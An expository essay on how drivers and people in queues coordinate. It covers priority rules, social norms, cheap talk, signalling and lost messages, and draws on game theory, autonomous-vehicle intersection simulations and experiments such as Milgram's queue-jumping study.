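In *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues (2019) simulated four cars under Japanese rules, which favour the car on the left. They dropped this rule whenever all four cars were present, and gave priority to a car that was more than two metres closer to the centre than another. If all the cars still stopped, those that detected the deadlock could accelerate with 25% probability at each 0.1-second step.

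Some of the simulated cars falsely assumed that they had priority. A law-abiding car compared the other cars' movements with its predictions and adopted the order of priority that best explained those movements. If the new order would have made it drive more aggressively, it switched only 25% of the time. In 1,000 runs from a standing start, three law-abiding cars and one that always tried to go first had no collisions. They crossed in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 5.7 for four law-abiding cars. Pruekprasert and colleagues suggest that the car that always tried to go first made the decision easier by forcing its way through. Collisions occurred only when one car accelerated and braked at random, in 0.4% of runs from a standing start and 1.1% of runs in which the cars were already moving.

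These results are too optimistic for real roads. The simulated cars had exact data on each other's positions and speeds, and they could brake at 50 metres per second squared, about five times as hard as an ordinary car. At the speed limit of 16.7 metres per second, they could stop in less than three metres.

*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019) describes a scheme that uses messages to protect the ordinary priority rules. A car without priority asks every nearby car with priority for permission. Each grants the request only if it predicts that the two will not be in the intersection at the same time, so a car with priority doesn't normally have to slow down. In an earlier version of the scheme, permission expired after a set time, which was dangerous if the car stalled halfway across. In the new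 version, permission lasts until the car sends a release message or the others calculate from its position that it has left, so a lost release message doesn't block the intersection. Silence never counts as permission, so a lost reply only makes the requesting car wait.

Deadlock is still possible if two cars ask the same two others for permission at the same time and each gets one grant and one refusal. Casimiro and colleagues resolve this by having the car with the newer request back off long enough for the other to collect both grants. The cars compare timestamps to decide whose request is newer, so the scheme assumes a shared clock.

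In their simulations, one car turned left across the path of another that had priority. The researchers tried 29 starting distances and counted those that led to at least one collision in ten runs. They compared the negotiation scheme with a risk estimator, software that brakes when it predicts danger:

| Situation | Risk estimator alone | Negotiation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
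| Turning car loses contact for 1–3 seconds (nine variants) | 34 of 261 | 0 of 261 | 1 of 261 |
| Turning car ignores priority | 2 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 2 of 29 |

Negotiation worked well even when messages were lost, but it made little difference when the turning car ignored priority. That car still sent all the messages the scheme required, then drove on whether or not it had permission.

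## Why do agents expect others to obey the rule, and object when they do not?

Drivers usually have a selfish reason to wait their turn, because going out of turn risks a crash. But if B, on the side road, expects A to brake, B can pull out first and get 2, leaving A with 1. In the crossing game, this raises B's expected payoff if B is more than 11/12 (about 92%) sure that A will brake. Queue-jumpers are in a similar position, since few people will fight over one place in a line. They do risk objections, though, because people in a queue tend to feel entitled to their turn.

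Some regularities create no such feeling. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert imagines a community where everyone has tea at four and everyone knows this, but nobody regards it as mandatory. When Sally invites Charles for five o'clock, he may be a little surprised, but he sees nothing improper in it. Charles would need something more than a regularity everyone knows about before he could complain.

### Four explanations

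Lewis called conventions "a species of norms". As Guala explains in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, Lewis argued that someone who follows a convention does what others prefer and have reason to expect, and that people generally presume one ought to do this unless there is a reason not to. Guala replies that the obligation then comes from outside the convention, partly from prudence and partly from a general norm against harming others. Lewis's account also fits queues badly. It assumes that everyone prefers to conform if the others do, but a person at the back of a queue might prefer to go to the front while everyone else waits.

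Bicchieri's theory fits this case better. In her view, people follow a social norm provided enough others follow it and think that one ought to. Disapproval can then remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose two people get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, but a person who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Both will be tempted to cheat, but if guilt or reproach reduces the cheater's payoff from 3 to 0, neither can gain by cheating a cooperator.

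The cognitive scientist Luca Tummolini and colleagues emphasise reliance. In their view, people who act on the expectation that others will comply acquire a claim on those others. For example, if a driver keeps up her speed because the side road has a stop sign, her safety depends on the driver on the side road stopping, so he wrongs her if he pulls out.

The fourth explanation is that the rule works like an agreement, although nobody negotiated it. In *Unwritten rules*, Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014) propose that people often engage in "virtual bargaining", doing what they would agree to do if they could negotiate, provided the result would be obvious to everyone. For example, two people moving a table can each take the nearer end without speaking. According to Misyak and colleagues, people know that they should keep to a virtual bargain, just as they should keep to a real one.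 The obvious objection is that someone who would have agreed to something has not agreed to it. Gilbert avoids this objection by arguing that people who take part in a shared practice make an actual joint commitment, which no one can cancel alone.

### Which bargain?

Misyak and colleagues also describe virtual bargaining mathematically. An agreement is feasible if neither party's most profitable way of breaking it would hurt the other. The parties choose the feasible agreement with the highest product of their gains, where each party's gain is measured against what it would get without an agreement.

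This doesn't determine who goes first at the crossing. If the drivers would otherwise randomise and get 0.154 each, "A goes first" gives them gains of 1.846 and 0.846, with a product of 1.56. "B goes first" gives the same product.

*Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people choose between equally good bargains by watching each other. If two cars face each other and one suddenly slows down, its driver is probably following the bargain in which the other car goes first.

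They tested the idea with a game whose payoffs are ranked in the same order as in the crossing game. Two players each decided whether to press a button. If only one pressed, that player got 7 points on average and the other got 3. If neither pressed, they got 1 each, and if both did, they got nothing on average. Each pair played 30 rounds without communicating. One player was red and the other blue, and before each round both saw a die land on red, blue or yellow. They could use the die like a traffic light or take turns.

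The model counted the partner's presses by colour and by odd and even rounds, and predicted that a player would hold back when the partner usually pressed. It matched 67.0% of choices, compared with 61.5% for a simpler model in which players repeat whatever has worked before. But it was the best fit for only 36 of the 118 players, or 24 on a measure that penalises complexity more heavily. The repetition model was the best fit for 30 players on both measures.

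Even if the model is right, it explains how people discover a rule better than why they resent violations. Le Pargneux and colleagues imagine a driver with a green light who sees that the other car did not stop and concludes that green may mean "stop" in this country. A driver who felt entitled to go would be more likely to honk in protest.

### Jumping the queue

In the spring of 1978, the psychologist Stanley Milgram's graduate students pushed into 129 queues around New York, at places such as ticket counters and betting shops. Milgram and colleagues published the results in 1986, and PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* (2008) describes the procedure. An intruder stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here," faced forward, and left after a minute, or sooner if someone objected. People reacted only about half the time,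 even counting dirty looks, and used physical force or a tap on the shoulder in about 10% of the queues.

In some trials two intruders went in together. In others, one or two of Milgram's assistants were already standing in the queue just behind the gap, and did not react. Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues (2014), in *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?*, reproduce the share of people who objected at each position:

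| Intruders | Assistants behind them | Person just ahead | First behind | Second behind | Third behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 23% | 36% | 14% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 13% | assistant | 17% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% | assistant | assistant | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 22% | 87% | 43% | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | assistant | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | assistant | assistant | 15% |

Everyone behind an intruder loses one place. The third person behind therefore loses as much as the first, but hardly anyone in that position objected, so this loss doesn't seem to be the only reason people object. The person just ahead of a lone intruder lost nothing and still objected in 23% of queues. The reliance account has trouble explaining this, because that person's turn did not depend on the intruder staying out. Bicchieri's theory allows anyone who accepts the norm to object, but it doesn't explain why most objections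 came from the person directly behind.

Two intruders seem to have provoked far more anger than one, but some of the difference may be due to location. According to *Milgram's Drawing Power of Crowds*, 18 of the 23 trials with two intruders and no assistants took place in the railway ticket queue at Grand Central, where people had trains to catch. The trials with a lone intruder included more relaxed queues.

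People who stayed silent may not have accepted the intrusion. PsyBlog lists some of Milgram's explanations for their silence, including that a person who challenges an intruder may lose their own place and that a fight would delay everyone.

A later experiment at Grand Central separated the effect of losing a place from the effect of seeing the rule broken. Schmitt, Dubé and Leclerc (1992) sent in intruders who either pushed in like strangers or acted as if they were joining a friend. Either way, the next person lost one place. *Milgram's Drawing Power of Crowds* reports that 48% of 60 people reacted when the intruder seemed to be a stranger, and 12% of another 60 reacted when the intruder seemed to be a friend. People therefore objected mainly to what they saw as a breach of the rule. Virtual bargaining can explain this, since people might agree to let friends join each other. Reliance can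 also explain it, if nobody counts on friends staying out.

Krawczyk and colleagues also cite a study by Ellen Langer and colleagues that casts some doubt on virtual bargaining. When someone asked to use a photocopier, 60% of people agreed. If the person added "because I'm in a rush", 94% did, but "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well, at 93%. People who were working out a fair bargain should have noticed that the second reason added no information. They may have considered the favour too small to think about carefully.

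### Nine rounds together

If a convention itself creates an obligation, people should be reluctant to break it even when they would profit from doing so. In *How history and convention create norms*, Guala and Mittone (2010) tested this with groups of three students at separate computers. In each of nine rounds, the students chose red or blue without communicating, and each earned 10 tokens if all three chose the same colour. Most groups soon settled on one colour.

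Before the tenth and last round, one student in each group of three privately learned that the payoffs had changed. Keeping to the group's colour would now earn each member 200 tokens, but switching would earn that student 300 and leave the other two with nothing. The others would find out only afterwards. Each token was worth three cents, so switching earned the student an extra 3 euros, but only 29% switched.

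Guala compares this with a one-off game in which two players chose a colour and a third then faced the same temptation. With no shared history, 68% switched. General kindness or fairness should have affected both games equally, so he concludes that repeated play gave the convention some force of its own. He doubts that people followed it out of habit, because people in a later experiment faced the temptation four times and did not learn to give in. They were also not repaying their partners' cooperation, because the result was the same when a computer made the partners' choices.

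But nine successful rounds may also have made the students feel like a team. A better comparison group would have worked together on something else without settling on a convention. The experiment also leaves open whether the students would have objected if someone else had switched. It supports the idea that people come to feel bound by a shared pattern, but doesn't show whether Gilbert, Bicchieri or someone else has the right explanation.

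### What a stop sign does

A new stop sign has no history of this kind, yet drivers obey it from the first day. They may obey because police enforce it, because they respect the law, or simply because everyone who sees the sign knows which outcome to expect. In Schelling's example, drivers tend to follow the gestures of a bystander who directs traffic when the lights fail, even though the bystander has no power to punish them.

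In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2003), the working version of a 2005 article, McAdams and Nadler studied this effect in a Hawk-Dove game. If one player insisted and the other yielded, the player who insisted won $2 and the other won nothing. If both yielded, they won $1 each, and if both insisted, they lost $1 each. McAdams and Nadler ran eight sessions of 10 to 14 people, who played about nine rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

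In two sessions, players had no outside guidance. In two others, everyone watched a spinner land on one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other yields. In the remaining four, a participant acting as leader recommended one of these outcomes on a blackboard. The leaders were picked by lottery in two of these sessions and earned the role on merit in the other two. The experimenters secretly told the leaders what to recommend, so their recommendations matched the spinner's results.

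Both the spinner and the leaders made the highlighted outcome more likely. The leaders had a significantly stronger effect than the spinner only when they had earned the role. So an announcement can help people coordinate without any threat behind it, although believing that the announcer deserves the position seems to help. But there were only two sessions of each kind, so one unusual group could have affected the results considerably.

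Drivers have more reason to obey a stop sign than players in the experiment had to obey an instruction to yield. A player who obeyed could expect to earn nothing, less than the 50 cents each player would average by randomising, whereas a driver who waits at a crossing still does better than by randomising. But drivers need much more confidence in the sign than players needed in the spinner. A player should insist if the other is more than 50% likely to yield, while a driver should go first only if that likelihood is above about 85%.

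### How violations erode reliance

Confidence in a rule can disappear quickly. Suppose A's experience of drivers on the side road is equivalent to 19 compliances in 20 cases, and A gives each new case the same weight as the old ones. If A then sees several violations in a row, the estimate changes as follows:

| Violations in a row | A's estimate that B will wait | Payoff from going | Payoff from waiting |
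|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19/20 = 95.0% | 1.40 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 19/21 = 90.5% | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 19/22 = 86.4% | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 19/23 = 82.6% | −0.09 | 0.17 |

After the third violation, the estimate is below 11/13, and A should wait despite having priority. Three compliances in a row would raise it to exactly 11/13, and a fourth would make going the better choice again.

An expectation based on a longer record is harder to overturn. A driver who has seen others obey in 190 of 200 cases also starts at 95%, and would need to see 25 violations in a row before giving up on the rule. But this driver would also take longer to notice if people really had stopped obeying.

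When drivers on the main road start to wait, drivers on the side road may notice and become more willing to pull out, which gives drivers on the main road even more reason to wait. Everyone who benefits from the rule therefore has an interest in stopping violations, even those that don't harm them directly.

This may explain the attitudes of some U2 fans queuing overnight for good places at a concert. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked them to imagine various intrusions. According to the British Psychological Society, the fans said they would be just as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead. The researchers suggested that fans saw any threat to the queue as a threat to their own place. But these intruders were imaginary, and Milgram's results show that many people say nothing to a real one.

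### When people say one thing and do another

Normative expectations can help when agents have little experience. Suppose A has seen drivers obey a new sign in four cases out of five. That gives an estimate of 80%, which is too low to rely on. But if A also knows that local drivers strongly disapprove of ignoring stop signs, A has further evidence that B will wait. This evidence only has to count as much as two more cases of obedience to raise the estimate to 6/7, or 86%, which is just high enough.

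Disapproval also changes B's payoff. If B is sure that A will brake, B gains an extra 1 by pulling out, so blame deters B only if it lowers B's payoff by more than 1. If people object only half the time, as in Milgram's queues, each objection has to lower B's payoff by more than 2.

However, disapproval may count for little if people can see that others break the rule anyway. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, studied this with dictator games, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They influenced what the dictators believed about other dictators' choices and about what other dictators thought one should do. When the two beliefs conflicted, only the belief about others' choices significantly predicted how the dictators divided the money.

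Other dictators' choices did not affect a dictator's own earnings, so strategy alone does not explain the result. Drivers at a crossing have an additional reason to go by what others do, because a wrong guess can cause a crash. But disapproval could also matter more on the road than in the experiment, because a driver who pulls out may have to face the person they cut off.

### Bad rules

The same expectations can keep a bad rule in place. Suppose a crash has a payoff of −1 for a lorry driver and −100 for a cyclist. If they randomised, the lorry driver's average payoff would be 0.5 and the cyclist's 0.02. The virtual-bargaining formula then gives "lorries first" a score of 1.47 and "cyclists first" only 0.99, so it favours whoever a crash would harm less. Misyak and colleagues accept that power shapes virtual bargains in this way. In their example, a despot and a servant who move a table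 together both know, without speaking, that the servant will take the longer walk.

A cyclist cannot safely abandon such a rule alone, because lorry drivers expect cyclists to give way. Normative expectations also discourage it, since cyclists may come to feel that they ought to give way, and lorry drivers may honk at those who don't. Students in Guala and Mittone's experiment gave up 3 euros to keep to a choice of colour that had begun more or less by accident, so people may well give up something to keep to a rule that disadvantages them.

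Normative expectations can also be wrong, since they are beliefs about what other people think. Most road users might privately prefer "cyclists first" while believing that everyone else approves of the existing rule. They would discover their mistake if they saw people break the rule without being blamed, but fear of blame makes such cases rare.

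## What does an explicit signal add, and when can it be believed?

When no rule covers an encounter, or the rule leaves a tie, the drivers can talk. Suppose B tells A by radio, "I will wait." If this makes A more than 85% sure that B will wait, A should go. But sending the message does not directly affect B's payoff, A cannot check it, and B can still go. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, and they disagree about when to believe them.

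*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes two tests for whether a message can be believed. A message is self-committing if a sender who expects the listener to believe it has reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If B tells A "I will wait", the message passes both tests. If A believes it, A will go, and B then gets 1 by waiting and −10 by going. If B planned to go, B would not want A to believe the message, since both would then go and crash. "I will go" also passes both. If A believes it, A will wait, and B then gets 2 by going and nothing by waiting. If B planned to wait, B would have no reason to make A wait too.

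In the 1980s, the economist Joseph Farrell argued that a message is credible if it is self-committing, meaning that the sender does best by following through if the receiver believes it. Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this is not enough, and gave the example of two hunters who each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, they get 9 each. Someone who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A rabbit hunter gets 7 if the other also hunts rabbits, but 8 if the other hunts stag and leaves all the rabbits. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner believes it gets 9 by hunting stag and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the partner to believe it, in order to get 8 instead of 7, so Aumann concluded that the message conveys no information.

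His objection also applies to Chicken, where a player who plans to yield wants the other player to expect them to go. It does not apply to the crossing game, where a driver who plans to wait wants the other to go. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) states the general condition, which the crossing game meets and Chicken does not: whatever action a player plans to take, that player must do best when the other makes the best reply to it.

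### When both drivers talk

If only B has a radio, B can say "I will go", A will wait, and B gets the payoff of 2. If both have radios, both want to say this. Real drivers often wave each other through instead, which this reasoning does not explain.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed this problem for firms that might enter a market with room for only one. The payoffs follow the same pattern as in the crossing game. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that the model relies on the assumption that a firm that stays out does better if its rival enters than if no firm does. This assumption is strange for most markets but natural for crossings.

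In the model, both drivers announce at the same moment whether they will go or wait. If one says "go" and the other says "wait", they do as they said. If they say the same thing, nothing distinguishes them and they randomise as before, for 0.15 each. Let *q* be the probability that a driver announces "go". Announcing "go" then pays 2(1 − *q*) + 0.15*q*, and announcing "wait" pays *q* + 0.15(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 24/35, or about 69%. Further rounds of talk help, but less and less:

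| Rounds of talk | Drivers agree | One goes, one waits | Both go | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% | 2.4% | 0.15 |
| One | 43% | 58% | 1.3% | 0.73 |
| Two | 59% | 70% | 1.0% | 0.95 |
| No limit | 63% | 73% | 0.9% | 1.00 |

A longer conversation gives each driver more reason to insist, because a failed round does no harm while others remain. With three rounds to come, each driver opens with "I will go" 96% of the time. Matthew Rabin later showed that, given enough rounds, each player in any game can expect at least their payoff from the other's favourite outcome, since they can always give in. At the crossing, this minimum payoff is 1, which equals the limit in the table.

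Any of the ordinary priority rules would give the drivers 1.5 on average. Farrell and Rabin usually prefer talk to convention because people can adapt what they say to the situation, but they accept that a rigid convention may do better when it is unclear who controls the conversation.

### Messages in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested one-way and two-way messages in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, where two players want to end up at the same place but each prefers a different one. Crawford (1998) reports in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that pairs coordinated 41% of the time without messages and 95% of the time when one player could send a message, almost always on the sender's favourite outcome. When both sent messages at once, pairs coordinated only 55% of the time, and three rounds of messages raised this to 63%.

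Crawford considers these results very close to Farrell's predictions. The benefit of a single two-way round may be smaller than it looks, though, because Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, put coordination without messages at 48%. Farrell and Rabin point out that many players announced moves they would have had no reason to carry out, apparently in the hope of an even better payoff. Two-way talk might therefore work better where nobody has that hope. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, again found that players earned more with one-way talk, this time when they could lie about how much they wanted each outcome, though about 80% told the truth.

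The stag hunt gave the opposite result. In *Communication in coordination games* (1992), the same research team found that both players chose the better but riskier outcome in 0% of cases without messages, 53% with one-way messages and about 90% with two-way messages. Nobody has to give way in a stag hunt, so two identical messages do not clash. The players lack reassurance, and they get more of it when both send messages.

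In that experiment, however, a player who took the safe option earned the same whatever the other did, and so gained nothing by lying. Clark, Kay and Sefton compared this game with one in which players could gain by lying. Ellingsen and Östling report that, with two-way messages, 70% of pairs reached the better outcome in the first game but only 19% in the second. Consistent with Aumann's objection, players promised to take the risk about as often in both games, but others believed them less when they had a reason to lie.

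*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) found the reverse with one-way messages in a game where senders could also gain by lying. Both players took the risk in 86% of cases with messages and 19% without. Senders who promised to take the risk kept their word 94% of the time. But when senders had to choose their move before writing the message, and receivers knew this, a promise led to the better outcome only 46% of the time, and the results did not differ significantly from those without messages. Perhaps people take a message as a promise only if the sender has yet to choose, and otherwise suspect an attempt to persuade them.

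Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared three games under the same conditions. The table combines their results with those for one-way messages above:

| Game | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? | What the figures count | Without messages | With one-way messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes (Cooper and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Pairs that coordinated | 41% | 95% |
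| Stag hunt, lying gains nothing (Duffy and Feltovich) | Yes | Yes | Pairs that coordinated | 51% | 84% |
| Stag hunt, lying pays (Charness) | Yes | No | Pairs that both took the risk | 19% | 86% |
| Chicken (Duffy and Feltovich) | Yes | No | Pairs in which exactly one yielded | 48% | 53% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (Duffy and Feltovich) | No | No | Players who cooperated | 22% | 40% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise to cooperate fails both tests. Messages still raised cooperation, which suggests that some people keep their word even when breaking it would earn them more. Messages did little in Chicken. The crossing game is the same type of game as the battle of the sexes, where messages from a single speaker raised coordination above the 85% that a driver needs. However, the players in that experiment risked only a little money,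 and drivers might trust a stranger less when a mistake could kill them.

Ellingsen and Östling explain why communication can work even when the sender could gain by lying. They assume that people tell the truth when they see no advantage in lying, and that some people suspect their partner hasn't thought the game through. These people take their partner's message at face value, so a sender who expects such a listener does best by announcing the action that leads to the better outcome and then taking it.

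Free conversation can have an even larger effect if the players will meet again. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) reports an experiment in which groups of four played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a three-in-four chance of another round each time. After the opening round, players cooperated 0.6% of the time without chat and 81% of the time when they could chat before the game began. When the chance of another round was only one in two, cooperation was barely worthwhile even for a player sure that the others would cooperate, and players who could chat cooperated 4% of the time. Chat removed the players' doubts about each other but did not make up for a weak incentive.

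### What does a flash of the headlights mean?

So far, the listener has understood the message, but nothing in the game guarantees this. If A ignores everything B says, B has no reason to say anything meaningful, and A is then right to ignore B. Farrell and Rabin call this a babbling equilibrium. People who share a language avoid it by starting from the usual meaning of the words and then asking whether the speaker has a reason to lie.

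Lewis showed in *Convention* that a signal's usual meaning is itself a convention. In his signalling games, a sender knows a fact that the receiver has to act on, and both want the action to suit the fact. His main example is the sexton who hung lanterns in a Boston church to tell Paul Revere how the British were coming, one if by land and two if by sea. The reverse code would have worked equally well. With two facts, two signals and two actions, each side has four possible policies, and only two of the sixteen combinations always lead to the right action, so the sexton and Revere needed to settle on the same one.

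Drivers do not all agree on what flashing headlights mean. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should flash only to let others know they are there, and should never take a flash as an invitation to proceed. Many drivers nevertheless use it to mean "go ahead". Either meaning would work if everyone used it. But if B flashes to mean "go ahead" and A takes it as "I am here", both wait, and if B flashes as a warning and A takes it as an invitation, both go.

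Because the second mistake is so much worse, a signal can be too unreliable to act on even when most drivers use it the same way. Suppose 80% of the drivers who flash at A are giving way. That is below the reliance threshold, so A should wait, even though the flash probably means "go ahead". Now suppose A also sees B slow down, and drivers who are giving way are three times as likely to do this as drivers who are not. The odds that B is giving way rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 92%, and A can go. The flash alone would not have been enough, and neither would the slowing alone if A had started with no idea what B would do.

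Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling, in *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, simulated combinations of implicit and explicit signals in 30,000 lane changes per condition. A joining car observed the acceleration of a car in the main lane and, in one condition, also its driver's eye contact and gestures. Communication improved the average payoff of both cars. When the cars did not know each other's characteristics, crashes fell by 36% but near misses rose by 17%, apparently because the joining car took more moderate risks. There were only about a dozen crashes per condition, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

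Bitar and colleagues conclude that cooperative communication can emerge from selfish motives, but they fixed the honesty of the signals in advance. Cooperative drivers made a friendly gesture 80% of the time and uncooperative drivers 20% of the time. Their simulation therefore shows that both sides gain from fairly honest signals, but it doesn't explain why the signals would stay honest.

### When messages get lost

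Even an honest message in a clear language may not arrive. Computer scientists illustrate this with two generals on opposite hills, who will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. One general sends "attack at dawn". The other receives it but knows that the sender is unsure of this, so he sends back an acknowledgement. Now he doesn't know whether his own message arrived, and each further acknowledgement leaves its sender with the same doubt.

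No number of acknowledgements solves the problem. Suppose a plan guaranteed that neither general would ever attack alone, and led both to attack once five messages had arrived. The general who sent the fifth cannot tell whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had not. The other would then have to attack too, or the guarantee would fail. Four messages would therefore be enough. By the same argument so would three, and eventually the generals would have to attack without any message. If they would not attack without a message, no such plan exists.

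Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), explain this in terms of common knowledge. After the first message, the second general knows the plan. After the reply, the first knows that the second knows. Each further message adds one level, but common knowledge requires infinitely many, so no finite number of messages can produce it. Halpern and Moses prove that an attack with this guarantee requires common knowledge, and that generals cannot gain it from messages that might not arrive.

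Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) turns the puzzle into a game with probabilities. Two players each choose A or B. On most days, they get 1 each if both choose A. On rare days, they get 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if both choose A. On any day, a player who chooses B alone loses 2, and the other gets nothing. Only player 1 learns what kind of day it is. On a rare day, her computer automatically emails player 2's, and the two computers then acknowledge each other's emails in turn until one gets lost. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the computers send 100 on average. Each player then sees how many emails their own computer sent.

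On an ordinary day there are no emails, and player 1 chooses A. If player 2 receives nothing, it is almost certainly an ordinary day, so he chooses A too. If player 1's computer has sent one email and received no reply, either the email got lost, with a probability of 1%, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with a probability of 0.99%. So there is a 50.25% chance that player 2 received nothing and will choose A. Choosing B would lose player 1 about half a point on average, so she chooses A. Player 2 is in the same position if his computer has sent one email, and the same reasoning applies after any number of emails. The players therefore never choose B, even when both know that it is a rare day.

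Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a real player who saw the number 17 on the screen would still hold back. The result also depends on the computers acknowledging each other's emails without a fixed limit. If player 1's computer sent one email and player 2's never replied, she could be 99% sure that he had received it. Her average payoff from choosing B would then be 0.97, provided he chose B on receiving the email, as he would have good reason to do. The players would coordinate on 99% of rare days. Automatic replies undermine this coordination because a player whose last message goes unanswered cannot tell whether that message or the reply to it was lost, and the two are almost equally likely.

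### A sign in plain view

A public event can produce all the levels at once. According to Lewis, some situations give everyone present reason to believe a fact and reason to believe that everyone else present has the same reason. Two people who see each other looking at the same sign don't have to confirm anything. The back of a stop sign has the same octagonal outline as the front, so a driver on the main road can often tell that a driver on the side road is facing one.

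A public suggestion can work in the same way. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which players could not talk, but all received the same non-binding suggestion. When the suggestion treated them equally, they coordinated 98% of the time, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When they considered the suggestion unfair, they coordinated 16% of the time.

Even a sign in plain view only comes close to common knowledge, because snow may cover it or the other driver may be looking at a phone. But in 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that a weaker condition, common *p*-belief, often works nearly as well. Everyone must believe the fact with a probability of at least *p*, believe with at least that probability that everyone else does, and so on. A single email that arrives 99% of the time creates common 99% belief when it arrives. In Rubinstein's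 endless chain, by contrast, some player is always only about 50% sure that the last email arrived.

At the crossing, the effect of a lost message depends on what the drivers do when they hear nothing. Suppose 10% of radio messages get lost. If B says "I will wait" and waits, and A goes only on hearing this, then A goes in 90% of encounters and both wait in the rest. They never crash, and B needs no acknowledgement. If A says "I will go" and goes, and B also goes unless it hears this, they crash in 10% of encounters, just as if one driver in ten ignored a priority rule.

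Sending "I will wait" three times would cut the failure rate from 10% to 0.1% if the losses were independent, but a lorry parked between the two cars might block all three messages.

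## When can a rule replace communication, and what is lost?

Messages cannot improve on a good priority rule in the crossing game. The drivers' payoffs add up to 3 when one goes and the other waits, whichever one goes, and every other outcome has a lower total. Two drivers who follow the same rule get a total of 3 every time.

A priority rule can do everything that messages could if the best order depends only on facts that all the agents can see, but it will sometimes produce a worse order if something that only one agent knows also matters. For example, if one driver is taking a sick child to hospital and the other cannot tell, a rule based on order of arrival may let the wrong driver go first.

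Agents can solve some coordination problems without a rule or messages. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, give the example of three robbers who want to steal a cake but scatter before agreeing on a plan. They can get in through the front door, which requires Casper's crowbar and Jesper's ladder, or through the basement, which requires Jonathan's lantern and the same ladder. Casper is useful only at the front door and Jonathan only at the basement, so Casper should go to the front door and Jonathan to the basement. Jesper will then succeed at either entrance. The drivers of two cars that meet head-on in a narrow street cannot reason like this, because swerving left and swerving right are equally good.

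### The cost of not knowing who is in a hurry

Suppose two agents meet and one has to wait. Each is urgent with probability 0.2, independently of the other, and waiting means a loss of 10 for an urgent agent and 1 for an ordinary one. Order of arrival is unrelated to urgency, so under first-come priority the agent who waits is urgent 20% of the time. The average loss per encounter is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8.

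If both agents truthfully reported whether they were urgent, an urgent agent would have to wait only when both were urgent, which happens in 4% of encounters. The average loss from waiting would fall to 0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 1 = 1.36, so communication reduces the loss by at most 1.44 per encounter.

All of this gain comes from the 32% of encounters in which exactly one agent is urgent. First-come priority makes the wrong agent wait in half of these encounters, and each mistake adds 9 to the loss. If agents are urgent with probability *p*, the average loss per encounter is *p*(1 − *p*) × 9, which is greatest when half of the agents are urgent. If only 1% are urgent, the loss is about 0.09, and a radio may not be worth installing.

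A better rule can recover some of the loss if urgency is partly visible. Suppose half of the urgent agents are ambulances, which everyone can recognise, and the rule lets ambulances go first and everyone else go in order of arrival. The average cost is then 2.08, halfway between 2.8 and 1.36. The rest of the loss comes from urgent agents who look like everyone else.

### Why everyone claims to be urgent

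So far the agents have told the truth. Suppose instead that they can lie about being urgent, and that order of arrival breaks the tie when both or neither claim urgency. Before they know who will arrive first, each has an even chance of winning a tie. Claiming urgency then lowers an agent's chance of waiting from 100% to 50% if the other agent also claims it, and from 50% to zero if the other does not.

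A claim therefore saves an urgent agent 5 and an ordinary agent 0.5 on average, whatever the other does, so both kinds of agent do best by claiming urgency. Once they all do, every encounter is a tie, order of arrival decides, and the cost returns to 2.8. Like the promise to hunt stag, the message fails because the sender wants the other agent to believe it whether or not it is true.

A fee for claiming urgency can restore honesty. If the fee is 1, an urgent agent will pay it to save 5, but an ordinary agent will not pay it to save 0.5. Any fee between 0.5 and 5 works, and if the money goes back to the road users, the total cost of waiting falls to 1.36 with nothing wasted. *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) applies a similar idea to connected cars, choosing the crossing order that saves the most time, weighted by how much each car's occupants value it. However, when priority has a price,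 a rich driver in no hurry may outbid a poor driver in an emergency.

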